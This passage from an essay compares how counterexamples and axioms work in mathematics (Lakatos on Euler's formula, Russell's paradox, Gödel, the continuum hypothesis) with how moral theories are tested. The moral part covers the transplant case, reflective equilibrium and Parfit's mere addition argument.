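The teacher instead asks where Cauchy's proof goes wrong for the picture frame. Step 1 fails because we can't cut out a face and stretch the rest flat. A rubber frame would inflate into a ring, not into a ball as a rubber cube would. The teacher keeps the proof and restricts the theorem to what he calls simple polyhedra, those we can stretch flat after removing a face. Lakatos calls this lemma-incorporation, because the lemma that failed becomes a condition of the theorem. The same condition excludes the hollow cube, the joined pyramids and the dodecahedron with star-shaped faces.

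The large cube with a small cube on top is simple but still gives 3. Here the proof fails at step 2, because the top of the large cube is a face shaped like a square ring, and a line from its outer rim to its inner rim does not cut it in two. Beta expects the teacher to restrict the theorem to solids with triangular faces, which would exclude even an ordinary cube. The teacher reads the proof more carefully and requires only that any diagonal cut its face in two. He calls such a face simply connected, which roughly means that it has no hole.

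Gamma now produces a cylinder. It has three faces (the top, the bottom and the curved side), two circular edges and no corners, so it gives 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. Alpha, who had mocked Delta for monster-barring, protests that no serious mathematician would call this a polyhedron. But the cylinder appears to meet both of the teacher's conditions. We can take off the bottom and stretch the rest flat. The condition that every diagonal of a face cuts it in two also holds for the circles, because a circle has no corners and so no diagonals. The theorem fails although every stated lemma is true, so the proof must depend on a lemma that nobody stated. Step 2 works only if we can divide every face into triangles by drawing diagonals, and we can't do this to a circle.

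In the method Lakatos calls proofs and refutations, mathematicians search for cases like this, state the hidden lemma and add it to the theorem's conditions. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes his summary, in which mathematicians respond to a global counterexample by returning to the proof to find the "guilty lemma", which they may have overlooked or misidentified.

Cauchy's actual proof also had a hidden lemma, that every polyhedron is simple, and the picture frame is a counterexample to it. J. C. Becker pointed out this assumption in 1869, 58 years after Cauchy's proof, and called it an error.

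### From 2 to 2 − 2*g*

The restricted theorem covers only solids for which the total is 2. But once mathematicians knew that the hole in the frame makes step 1 fail, they could ask how a hole changes the total.

A long square bar divided into four lengths by rings of edges has 20 corners, 36 edges and 18 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces gives 20 − 36 + 18 = 2. Bending the bar into a picture frame and gluing its ends together removes the two end faces, merges their eight corners into four, and merges their eight edges into four. The total is now 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The lost corners and edges cancel out, so the total falls by 2, the number of lost faces. Joining another pair of faces in this way makes another hole and lowers the total by another 2.

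The general formula is therefore *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 − 2*g*, where *g* is the number of holes. It applies to any closed surface in space (one without a border) that is in one piece and has only simply connected faces.

This formula also accounts for the other counterexamples. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces without holes, which give 2 + 2 = 4. The small stellated dodecahedron, with its stars counted as faces, gives −6, the value for a surface with four holes. If we treat each star as a pentagon that crosses itself, the solid is such a surface, though it passes through itself in ordinary space.

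The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes a cube with a square hole drilled through it, which has a ring-shaped face at each end of the hole. Beta would exclude this solid because of its tunnel, but it gives 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The ring-shaped faces bring the total back up to 2. If we draw two edges across each ring to divide it into two simply connected faces, the count becomes 16 − 28 + 12 = 0, as it should be for a solid with one hole.

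As Aberdein and Ashton note, the long search for a proof led mathematicians to redefine most of the concepts in the original conjecture. Whether a face is simply connected became an important question because a step in the proof depends on it. Mathematicians would have had little reason to ask it from looking at cubes and pyramids.

### Is Euler's formula typical?

Lakatos worked out his account mainly on this one theorem, which Kerber says is not central to mathematics. His classroom dialogue also idealises the history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one character makes a historical claim that Lakatos himself calls false in a footnote, and that the text includes a made-up quotation from Galileo. The dates and names in the footnotes are better evidence of what happened than the order in which the pupils speak.

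Lakatos's second example is Cauchy's 1821 claim that if a sequence of continuous functions converges, its limit is also continuous. A continuous function is roughly one whose graph has no jumps. The functions *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on, for *x* from 0 to 1, are a counterexample. None of their graphs has a jump. But as the power grows, the result gets closer to 0 for every *x* below 1 and stays at 1 when *x* is 1. The limit is therefore 0 everywhere except at *x* = 1, where it jumps to 1.

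Cauchy's proof needs the functions to approach their limit at a similar pace everywhere, and these do not. Raising 0.9 to the 44th power brings it below 0.01, but 0.99 has to be raised to the 459th, and no single power is high enough for every *x* below 1. Mathematicians call the missing condition uniform convergence, and adding it makes the theorem true.

Uniform convergence is a proof-generated definition, which in Werndl's reading of Lakatos means one that mathematicians need in order to prove a particular result they value. Some critics had said that counterexamples drove older mathematics but not the mathematics of the twentieth century. Werndl therefore examined how mathematicians justify definitions of randomness in ergodic theory, a twentieth-century field that studies how systems behave over long periods. She found three common kinds of justification that Lakatos had missed. For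 example, mathematicians often defend a definition because it captures an idea that helps describe the natural world. She also found that the same definition can have different justifications in different arguments.

Werndl's cases come from one field, which cannot represent all of modern mathematics any more than one theorem can. But they are enough to show that proof is not the only respectable source of definitions. They are a weaker objection to Lakatos's advice about counterexamples, much of which she accepts.

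### Does the method apply to formalised mathematics?

Lakatos said he was writing about informal mathematics, which he also called quasi-empirical, as opposed to derivations in a formal system whose rules are fixed in advance. Scholars disagree about how much of modern mathematics he meant to include. According to Werndl, Corfield argued in 1997 that Lakatos did not extend his account to the established branches of twentieth-century mathematics. Werndl finds this implausible because Lakatos applied the account to Constantin Carathéodory's 1914 work on measurable sets (sets with a well-defined size, such as a length or an area) and to metamathematics, the mathematical study of formal systems. As Larvor pointed out in 1998, Lakatos stressed in his doctoral thesis that the account does not cover all of mathematics. The most natural conclusion is that he thought it covered much of modern mathematics,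 but not all of it.

Werndl does accept Corfield's main point that Lakatos failed to see how relevant his ideas are to highly formalised mathematics. Proof assistants illustrate this relevance. Someone formalising Cauchy's proof in Lean would get stuck at step 1 and discover the hidden lemma there, even if she had never thought of a picture frame. But if she chose a definition of "polyhedron" that excluded frames, Lean could accept her theorem, and a colleague who offered a frame as a counterexample could only object that her definition was bad.

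### What makes a counterexample binding

Delta detests the picture frame, but he never disputes that it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which anyone can count. Rho and his opponents get different totals for the small stellated dodecahedron, but only because they mean different things by "face", and each side can confirm the other's arithmetic. This is an advantage over thought experiments in ethics, such as the footbridge case, where people can agree on exactly what happens and still disagree about whether it is wrong.

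The teacher says that a counterexample is an objective criticism only if both sides agree on what their terms mean. When they don't, he asks for a solid that fits even the strictest definition offered so far, other than the one that makes the formula true by definition. The picture frame passes this test. Delta can reject the frame as a counterexample only by producing a new definition after he has seen it, and everyone in the room can see him do this and work out which other solids the new definition excludes.

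This breaks no rule of logic, so a determined monster-barrer can keep doing it forever. But some definitions are better than others. Lakatos concedes, in a footnote quoted in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, that polyhedra at first have little in common except their name, but he thinks this becomes less true as the theory develops. The number of holes is evidence for his view, because it determines *V* − *E* + *F* for every surface that meets the conditions, whatever anyone calls the solid.

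Delta can refuse to call a picture frame a polyhedron, and his opponents can insist that it is one, but both sides have to accept that its total is 0.

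## What checks the axioms?

A correct proof makes a theorem only as certain as the axioms it starts from. Lean's kernel would accept the same proof even if one of the axioms were false. Something other than proof therefore has to support the axioms.

Maddy (1988), in *Believing the axioms. I*, imagines asking a beginning student why we believe the theorems of mathematics, and the student replies that we have proofs. The usual reason given for believing the axioms is that they are obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals* describes a second traditional answer, that the axioms define the subject, so anyone who rejects them would be talking about something else. Both answers sound reasonable for a statement such as "every whole number has a next one", but an excellent logician once relied on a principle that sounds almost as harmless and was false.

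### Russell's paradox

Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from pure logic in *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (two volumes, 1893 and 1903). His system implied that any condition determines a set, the collection of everything that meets it. The condition "is a teacup" determines the set of teacups, and a condition that nothing can meet determines the empty set. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found that a contradiction follows from this in three lines.

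1. For any condition, there is a set whose members are exactly the things that meet it.
2. So there is a set *R* whose members are exactly the sets that are not members of themselves.
3. So *R* is a member of *R* exactly when *R* is not a member of *R*.

Most sets are not members of themselves. The set of teacups, for example, isn't a teacup. *R* is the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If *R* is a member of itself, it fails the condition for being in *R*, and if it is not, it meets the condition.

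Russell wrote to Frege about this on 16 June 1902, when the second volume was already in press. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox*, Frege replied that his Basic Law V was false. Under this law, which implies line 1, two conditions determine the same collection exactly when the same things meet both. In a hasty appendix, Frege admitted that the law had never seemed as evident to him as the others. He also suggested a repair, but it failed too.

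Frege could not keep the system and tolerate one odd set, since anything follows from a contradiction. Both 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5 could be proved from his axioms, so a proof from them was no reason to believe anything. Still, nobody began to doubt that 2 + 2 = 4. Mathematicians kept the arithmetic and looked for better axioms to derive it from. Much of Frege's derivation survives if we drop Law V and start from the principle that two collections have the same number of members exactly when we can pair off their members.

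The contradiction left open what should replace line 1. Russell tried several remedies over the next few years before settling on a theory of types, which roughly sorts sets into levels and lets a set contain only things from a lower level. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo proposed that a condition can only pick out members of some set *A* that we already have, and most mathematicians now use this restriction.

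Under Zermelo's rule, we can take any set *A* and let *R* be the set of all members of *A* that are not members of themselves. If *R* were in *A*, we would have the old contradiction, so *R* is not in *A*. The argument that showed Frege's system was inconsistent now proves that no set contains everything.

Henri Poincaré objected in 1909 that Zermelo had tried to keep contradictions out without checking whether his axioms already contained any. With some later additions, Zermelo's axioms became ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are more than strong enough for ordinary mathematics. Nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC in about a century of use.

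### Gödel's second theorem

David Hilbert hoped to meet worries like Poincaré's with a proof of consistency that used only simple, finite reasoning. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a large class of systems cannot provide such a proof even with all their own resources. His second incompleteness theorem applies to any system that meets these conditions:

- A mechanical procedure can decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules.
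- The system includes a modest amount of arithmetic, with both addition and multiplication.
- The system is consistent.

The theorem is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, which turned "this is a proof of that" into a claim about numbers. He then constructed a statement *G* that the system proves equivalent to the claim that *G* has no proof in the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* outlines the rest of the argument as follows.

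1. Suppose the system proved *G*. It could then check this proof and prove that *G* has a proof, which is equivalent to the denial of *G*. The system would be inconsistent. So if it is consistent, it does not prove *G*.
2. The system has enough arithmetic to carry out step 1 itself. So it proves "if this system is consistent, then *G*".
3. If it also proved "this system is consistent", it would prove *G*, and by step 1 it would be inconsistent.

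On a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, the system cannot refute *G* either. *G* is then independent of the axioms, meaning they neither prove nor refute it. Gödel's first theorem states that every system of this kind has some independent statement. Some weaker systems, which don't meet the theorem's conditions, have none. The standard axioms for whole numbers with addition but no multiplication prove or refute every statement in their language, and Alfred Tarski found axioms for Euclidean geometry that do the same.

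Gödel's theorem does not imply that nobody can know whether arithmetic is consistent, though people sometimes conclude this. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent. But proving that ZFC is consistent requires an assumption that ZFC does not prove, and the same problem then arises for that assumption. For the same reason, the formal proof about con-leche, the verified kernel for Lean, had to assume the consistency of some other theory.

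A system's proof of its own consistency would give little reason to trust it, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency. Most mathematicians trust Peano arithmetic because its axioms seem plainly true of the numbers we count with, and because generations of people have used them without finding a contradiction. These are good reasons, but neither is a proof from more certain premises.

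### Consistent but false

Even a guarantee of consistency would not show that the axioms are true. Suppose that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and add an axiom saying that it is inconsistent. The enlarged system is still consistent, even though its new axiom is false. If it led to a contradiction, we could refute the new axiom within Peano arithmetic, just as we refute the assumption that √2 is rational. We would then have proved Peano arithmetic's consistency from its own axioms, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

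The enlarged system is therefore consistent, although one of its axioms is false. In it we can prove that some number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 from Peano arithmetic. We can also prove that this number is not 0, not 1, not 2, and so on for each particular number. We would need all of these infinitely many theorems to derive a contradiction, but a proof has only finitely many lines.

We could therefore search this system for contradictions forever without finding out that it contains a false axiom. Similarly, if Ann gives up one of her conflicting beliefs about promises, the others may be consistent and still be wrong.

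### The continuum hypothesis

The best-known gap in ZFC concerns the sizes of infinite sets. Two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. By this standard there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since we can pair each number *n* with 2*n*. But in 1874 Georg Cantor proved that we cannot pair off the whole numbers with the real numbers, which include every infinite decimal.

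Cantor later found a simpler argument. Take any list of infinite decimals, one for each whole number. Write down a new decimal that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. The new decimal is not on the list, so no list contains them all. (We should avoid the digits 0 and 9, because 0.4999… and 0.5 are the same number.)

The continuum hypothesis is that there is no size in between, so every infinite set of real numbers can be paired off either with the whole numbers or with all the real numbers. Cantor tried hard to prove it and failed, and Hilbert put it first on his list of problems.

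Gödel and Paul Cohen eventually explained why no one had managed to prove or refute the continuum hypothesis. In work announced in 1938 and published in full in 1940, Gödel started from any universe of sets that satisfies the axioms and kept only the sets definable, stage by stage, from earlier ones. He showed that ZFC and the continuum hypothesis both hold in this smaller universe. In 1963 Cohen invented forcing, a technique for adding new sets to a universe, and used it to construct one in which ZFC holds and the continuum hypothesis fails. Anything that follows from the axioms holds in every universe that satisfies them, so if ZFC is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis.

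The four-colour conjecture was open for more than a century because nobody had found the right argument, but no argument from ZFC will ever settle the continuum hypothesis. Cohen concluded that the question has no answer, a view now known as pluralism about set theory. Gödel thought mathematicians needed more axioms, which would also require a way to tell good axioms from bad ones.

### Judging axioms by their consequences

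In a 1947 paper on Cantor's problem, Gödel described two ways to support a new axiom. One is to show that it follows from what we mean by a set. The other is to study its "success", by which he meant its fruitfulness, especially its verifiable consequences. Mathematicians can also prove these consequences without the axiom, but with much more effort. Barton, Ternullo and Venturi (2020), in *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory*, note that philosophers now call the two kinds of support intrinsic and extrinsic, and that the distinction plausibly goes back to Russell in 1907. Russell had seen that people were surer of 2 + 2 = 4 than of any axioms for it, which gave him good reason to draw the distinction.

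The theory of the real numbers meets Gödel's second standard well. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin used it to prove the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes below any large number. Their proofs relied heavily on calculus, although the theorem is only about whole numbers. In 1949 Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős published proofs of the same theorem that did not use these methods. This is rather like confirming a physical theory's prediction with a different instrument.

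Mary Tiles objected that it is circular to support the foundations of mathematics by their consequences, since the foundations are supposed to support the consequences. This seems right when a consequence has no other support, but it is less convincing for the prime number theorem, which has a proof of its own. William Tait objected that the success of a new axiom is poor evidence that it is true of sets, just as the convenience of adding "points at infinity" where parallel lines meet doesn't show that there are such points in Euclidean space. An inductive argument of Gödel's kind can indeed go wrong, because a false axiom can have any number of true consequences. For example, Peano arithmetic still proves all its old theorems after we add the false claim that it is inconsistent.

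Penelope Maddy developed Gödel's second idea furthest. In two papers published in 1988, she collected the arguments short of proof that set theorists give for and against axioms. In her book *Defending the Axioms* (2011), she concluded that only extrinsic support ultimately justifies an axiom. In her view, an axiom's fit with the concept of set matters only because it tends to go with useful results. She also denied that usefulness is a matter of taste. She thought axioms should be judged by how much deep mathematics they make possible, and that a mathematician's fondness for a certain kind of theorem does not make such theorems deep.

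Barton and colleagues doubt that either kind of support can settle a dispute. People have understood sets in several ways, for example as collections built up in stages or as any collection that isn't too big, and these concepts favour different axioms. Success is also hard to define, because nearly every serious proposal succeeds in some way.

They also cite experiments by Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein, who asked mathematicians to rate a proof from a book of supposedly perfect proofs without telling them where it came from. The ratings varied greatly, and neither the mathematicians' fields nor their seniority predicted them. This is awkward for Maddy, but perhaps only slightly, because people who disagree about a single proof might still agree about which axioms have transformed a subject over fifty years.

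### Rival axioms

Gödel's smaller universe is known as *L*, and the axiom *V* = *L* is that no sets exist outside it. This axiom makes the continuum hypothesis true and answers many other open questions. It looks excellent when judged by its fruitfulness, but many set theorists reject it because it leaves out too much. In 1961 Dana Scott proved that it rules out measurable cardinals, a kind of extremely large infinite set that many of them want to study.

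Gödel hoped that large cardinal axioms, which assert the existence of very large infinite sets, would settle the continuum hypothesis. These axioms have answered many other questions that ZFC leaves open. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* notes the irony of Gödel's choice of test case, since the standard axioms settle essentially all questions of lower complexity than the continuum hypothesis but, as Azriel Levy, Robert Solovay and others showed, cannot settle the hypothesis itself.

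The most impressive evidence for large cardinals comes from infinite games. Two players take turns naming whole numbers, producing an infinite sequence. The first player wins if the sequence belongs to a set chosen in advance. Under the axiom of determinacy, one player has a winning strategy in every such game. The axiom implies that sets of real numbers are well behaved, but it contradicts the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians pick one member from each of infinitely many sets at once. Set theorists mostly keep the axiom of choice and restrict determinacy to games whose winning sets have suitable definitions.

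Donald Martin, a leading expert on these games, wrote in 1977 that a restricted axiom of this kind was "certainly not self-evident". In the 1980s, however, set theorists proved that determinacy for these games follows from strong large cardinal axioms, and that determinacy in turn implies that there are smaller universes containing comparable large cardinals. Kai Hauser argued that this agreement supports both kinds of axiom, since people had proposed them for different reasons. His argument is fair, and the agreement is probably the closest thing in set theory to two laboratories getting the same result. Still, a sceptic could reply that two systems can be closely related without either being true.

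There is no comparable agreement about the continuum hypothesis. Martin's Maximum, an axiom that roughly requires the universe to contain many of the sets that forcing could add, implies that the hypothesis is false. Hugh Woodin built a separate case against it, and in 2021 David Asperó and Ralf Schindler proved that a strengthened form of Martin's Maximum implies an axiom that Woodin had used. By then Woodin was working on another programme, Ultimate-*L*, whose central axiom would make the hypothesis true. Supporters of Martin's Maximum can cite the 2021 result as a convergence, but people who think a universe like *L* is the natural end of their own research can claim a convergence too. Barton and colleagues think the concept of set could legitimately develop in either direction, and nobody has a test that would decide between them.

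### Does mathematics have empirical feedback?

So far we have assumed that observation has no say in the choice of axioms. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam denied this. Their indispensability argument has two premises:

1. We should believe in the things that our best scientific theories cannot do without.
2. Those theories cannot do without numbers, functions and other mathematical objects.

An astronomer who predicts an eclipse relies on calculus as well as on the law of gravity. Quine thought that a successful prediction supports both, and that we should therefore believe in mathematical objects. Nobody needs a moral claim to predict an eclipse, so the argument does not obviously help ethics.

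Hartry Field rejected the second premise and in 1980 reformulated part of Newton's theory of gravity without numbers, but no one has done the same for all of modern physics. I think Elliott Sober raised a more serious problem for the idea that experiments test mathematics. Competing physical theories usually rely on the same mathematics, so an experiment that favours one theory cannot favour that mathematics over an alternative. When Newton's theory gave a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury, Einstein corrected the error with a new theory of gravity, and almost nobody considered changing arithmetic instead.

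The argument also covers only the mathematics that scientists use. Quine accepted this and regarded the highest reaches of set theory as recreation. He favoured *V* = *L* partly because it keeps the universe of sets small. Maddy agrees with him that we should learn what is real from science and not from an earlier philosophy, but she disagrees with several of his doctrines. According to Anderson (2000), in *A Move to More Fruitful Ground?*, she objected that Quine and Putnam's account does not fit what mathematicians do, because they accept axioms without waiting for physicists to need them.

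Lakatos and Putnam both thought mathematics could resemble science without depending on experiments. In the traditional picture, truth passes down from the axioms to the theorems. Lakatos argued that in a quasi-empirical theory it matters more that falsity passes back up, because a false consequence shows that something it was derived from is false. Frege's system fits this description well. Putnam added that mathematicians can also support a general claim by testing its instances, much as physicists do, except that they establish each instance by proof or calculation rather than observation.

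This seems to be the best description of how mathematicians evaluate axioms, but the feedback is internal to mathematics, not empirical. Somebody who runs a long calculation on a computer relies on observation in the sense that she has to look at a screen and trust the machine. But she learns a fact about numbers, which she could in principle have worked out by reasoning alone. This feedback can be very strong, but only for claims that imply something we can calculate.

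### What a calculation can reach

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes; for example, 10 = 3 + 7. If it is false, some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, and we could show this with a finite calculation, by subtracting each smaller prime from that number and finding that the remainder is never prime.

If Goldbach's conjecture were false, a calculation using even weak axioms of arithmetic could refute it. A proof that Peano arithmetic cannot refute the conjecture would therefore also prove it true.

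Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. That is encouraging, but a finite calculation can be too long for anyone to carry out. The standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number gives slightly too many in every case anyone has computed. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it sometimes gives too few. The first such case is probably near 10³¹⁶, which is too large for anyone to reach by counting primes.

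A calculation could refute some axioms, just as it could refute Goldbach's conjecture. One large cardinal axiom implies that ZFC is consistent, which means that no number codes a proof of a contradiction from ZFC. Finding such a number would refute the axiom. In 1971 Kenneth Kunen refuted a stronger axiom, proposed by William Reinhardt, by showing that it contradicts the axiom of choice.

The continuum hypothesis carries no such risk. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, whether we add the hypothesis or its denial to ZFC, we can prove exactly the same claims of Goldbach's kind, in which every whole number passes a test a computer can run. If a calculation refuted one of these claims after we had derived it from ZFC and the continuum hypothesis, it would refute ZFC, because we could have derived the claim from ZFC alone. It would give us no evidence about the hypothesis.

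Mathematicians' checks are therefore strongest for derivations and finite calculations, and weakest for the choice of axioms. This weakness rarely hinders their work. Set theorists who disagree about the continuum hypothesis can still check each other's proofs, and the proof that √2 is irrational uses hardly any of the axioms they argue about.

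## What can refute a moral theory, and can a moral conclusion be proved?

Simple utilitarianism is the view that the right act is always the one that produces the most welfare, counting everyone's equally. In the best-known case against it, popularized by Judith Jarvis Thomson, a surgeon has five patients who will each die without a new organ. A healthy man whose organs suit all five comes in for a check-up. The surgeon could kill him painlessly and use his organs to save the five, and nobody would ever find out. Most people think killing him would be murder.

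The case brings three claims into conflict.

1. The right act is always the one that produces the most welfare.
2. Killing the visitor would produce the most welfare.
3. Killing the visitor would be wrong.

They cannot all be true. The critic keeps claims 2 and 3 and concludes that simple utilitarianism is false. A single counterexample also refuted the claim about primes, but anybody could confirm that counterexample by multiplying, while no calculation can show that an act is wrong.

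### Three replies to the transplant case

Some utilitarians reject claim 3. They think the surgeon should kill the visitor if the facts are exactly as stated. They explain our horror as a habit that serves us well in real hospitals, where killing a patient almost never has the best outcome, but that may mislead us about an imaginary one.

Peter Singer argued along these lines about the footbridge case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. In experiments that Joshua Greene and colleagues published in 2001, brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered pushing the man than when they considered similar but less personal ways of causing a death. Singer suggested that this response evolved when people could only kill at close quarters, and he saw no moral importance in that. This may weaken the footbridge judgement, but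 evolution presumably also shaped the belief that five deaths are worse than one, which utilitarians want to keep.

Others amend claim 1. Rule utilitarians hold that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most welfare. A rule that let surgeons kill patients for their organs would keep sick people away from hospitals, so the surgeon must not kill. This repair is better than an exception for surgeons because, like lemma-incorporation, it changes the theory at the point where it failed, and for a reason utilitarians already had. But a critic can ask about the rule "never kill a patient unless nobody will ever find out". If accepting that rule would produce more welfare, the surgeon may kill after all. Rule utilitarians can answer that surgeons would misjudge their chances of secrecy and that the public would learn what rule they followed. That is probably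 true, but it makes the killing wrong only because surgeons make mistakes and patients would be afraid.

A third group denies claim 2 by redescribing the case. They point out that transplants can fail, that nurses might reveal the killing, and that a surgeon who has killed once may do it again. The critic can stipulate that none of this will happen. But the critic then has to keep adding conditions to protect the counterexample, whereas in Lakatos's classroom Delta had to keep inventing definitions to protect the formula. Each condition takes the case further from anything people have experienced, which makes their judgement about it less trustworthy.

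Each reply leaves a consistent set of beliefs, so the case cannot force a utilitarian to give up the theory. But the case can still be a good reason to give up the theory for someone who is surer that the killing is wrong than that the theory is right.

### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers mostly deal with such conflicts by seeking reflective equilibrium, the state reached by adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955, without using the name, in a discussion of logic. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, he held that we justify an inference by showing that it follows valid rules, and justify the rules by showing that they agree with the inferences we accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, we have to change one of them.

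John Rawls gave the method its name and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The steps below are a rough combination of his account and the recipe in *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a set of Harvard course notes.

1. Collect your moral judgements, both about particular cases and about general matters.
2. Keep the considered ones, which you made when you were well informed, calm and had nothing to gain.
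3. Propose principles that would account for them.
4. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, revise whichever seems less credible.
5. Consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, and revise again.
6. Stop when you are no longer inclined to change anything.

Suppose someone starts from the transplant case and proposes that nobody may cause one death to prevent several. She then considers a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless she diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. She thinks she may divert it, so she narrows her principle to forbid only using a person's body as a means of saving others. The new principle fits both cases, and it also forbids pushing the man off the footbridge, which she had not considered when she wrote it.

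Stopping after step 4 gives a narrow equilibrium, which leaves her original opinions mostly intact. Rawls and his follower Norman Daniels favoured the wide version, which includes step 5 and allows any belief to change. Daniels added that the background theories need support of their own. Suppose I judge that nobody should be very badly off, and I defend this with the theory that nobody is responsible for their choices. If I believe the theory only because of that judgement, it gives the judgement no further support.

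The most common objection is that the method may only make a person's prejudices consistent. Richard Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think people's confident moral beliefs are credible. The result could be a coherent fiction. Rawls's advice to discard hesitant judgements could make this worse. The Stanford entry mentions someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull towards equality. If he has to discard that feeling at the start, he loses the belief most likely to correct the others.

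Defenders reply that this is mainly a problem for narrow equilibrium, because a person who has honestly considered every serious argument against his views is usually better placed than one who has not. They admit that someone with an unshakeable belief in random killing might keep it through this process, but compare him to a creationist who follows scientific procedure and still gets unreasonable results. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because other scientists can point to fossils that the creationist's theory fails to explain, whereas there is no equivalent evidence that a consistent believer in random killing would have to explain.

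Judgements also vary for reasons that everyone agrees are irrelevant. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2015 that the order and wording of moral cases affected professional philosophers' answers, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. People can treat this finding as one more background theory and try to compensate, for instance by reading the cases in a different order. This helps if their answers then settle, but it doesn't show which answer to keep if they continue to vary.

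Another objection is that a single set of starting beliefs can lead to several equilibria. In the transplant case, for example, giving up any one of the three claims removes the contradiction. T. M. Scanlon advises tracing two people's reasoning back to where they diverged and asking who made the better decision there. If neither did, he says, the two views may be equally justified, which is a form of pluralism and does not make justification relative to each person. Tracing the divergence often reveals a factual mistake or an argument that one side had not heard, but it may end where one person is surer of claim 1 and the other of claim 3. Rawls accepted that there might be no unique result even for one person. He set the question aside, calling the method "a kind of psychology" that need not presuppose objective moral truths.

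Singer called wide reflective equilibrium "close to vacuous", because its defenders absorb every criticism by adding it to the list of things to consider. Scanlon largely agreed, but pointed out that the method still rules out treating any class of judgements as settled in advance. A related worry is that nobody could state the method exactly. Beisbart, Betz and Brun answer it in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* with a formal model of an agent who adjusts her commitments and a theory to each other, though an agent who follows a precise method can still start from bad commitments.

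Mathematicians did something similar when they gave up Frege's Basic Law V and kept 2 + 2 = 4, but this was much easier for them because they all started with the same arithmetic.

### The mere addition argument

Philosophers can also state the principles and steps of a moral argument explicitly enough for it to count as a proof. The standard example is Derek Parfit's mere addition argument, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The following version differs slightly from his in that everyone who exists at the start benefits.

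Suppose we can measure a person's welfare, meaning how good their life is for them, and that a life with welfare above 0 is worth living. One million people each have welfare 100.

1. Raise each of them to 101 and add another million people at welfare 1. The original people are better off, and the newcomers have lives that are just worth living.
2. Give all two million people welfare 52. The average was 51, so total welfare rises from 102 million to 104 million, and the inequality disappears.

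If both changes are improvements, two million people at 52 are better than one million at 100. We can then repeat the steps, starting from the two million.

| Round | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 million | 100 | 100 million |
| 1 | 2 million | 52 | 104 million |
| 2 | 4 million | 28 | 112 million |
| 3 | 8 million | 16 | 128 million |
| 4 | 16 million | 10 | 160 million |
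| 5 | 32 million | 7 | 224 million |

Each round halves everyone's welfare and adds 2, so with these amounts welfare never falls below 4. Smaller amounts bring it closer to zero. If each gain is only 0.01 and the newcomers start with a welfare of 0.01, fourteen rounds produce more than 16 billion people with welfare below 0.05.

The argument uses three principles.

- Dominance addition: if everyone in a population gains, and we also add people whose lives are worth living, the result is better.
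- Non-anti-egalitarianism: if two populations are the same size, one with more total welfare and perfect equality is better than one with less welfare and inequality.
- Transitivity: if C is better than B, and B is better than A, then C is better than A.

A is the original population of one million, and Z is the population of 16 billion. Dominance addition implies that each enlarged population is better than the one before it, and non-anti-egalitarianism implies that each equalised population is better still. These 28 comparisons and transitivity together imply that Z is better than A. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who denies that Z is better than A must reject at least one of the three principles.

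The proof is valid, but people can draw opposite conclusions from it. A utilitarian who cares about total welfare can take it as a reason to accept that Z is better. Parfit, who found that incredible, took it as evidence that one of the premises is wrong, though the proof does not show which.

Each way of blocking the conclusion has an implication that is hard to accept. Someone who ranks populations by average welfare will reject dominance addition, because step 1 lowers the average from 100 to 51. But she must also accept that, starting from a million people at 100, it is better to add 10,000 people in agony at −100 than a million good lives at 50. The people in agony lower the average only to about 98, while the good lives lower it to 75. Someone who thinks that a few excellent lives matter more than any number of mediocre ones can reject non-anti-egalitarianism, but he must then prefer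 a population that is less equal and has less total welfare.

Larry Temkin proposed in 1987 that we give up transitivity. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL*, tested this idea with the proof assistant Isabelle. They used Parfit's original version, in which the first group gains nothing. Its three claims are that the original population A is better than the equalised population B, that the enlarged population A+ is at least as good as A, and that B is better than A+. An automated prover derived a contradiction from these claims when transitivity was assumed, but when it was dropped, a program that searches for models found one in which all three claims are true.

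They also found that we can avoid the contradiction by replacing transitivity with a weaker condition, that no chain of improvements leads back to its starting point. The three claims meet this condition if A+ and A are equally good. The condition helps less with the version above, where A+ is strictly better than A, because anyone who also thinks A is better than B violates it.

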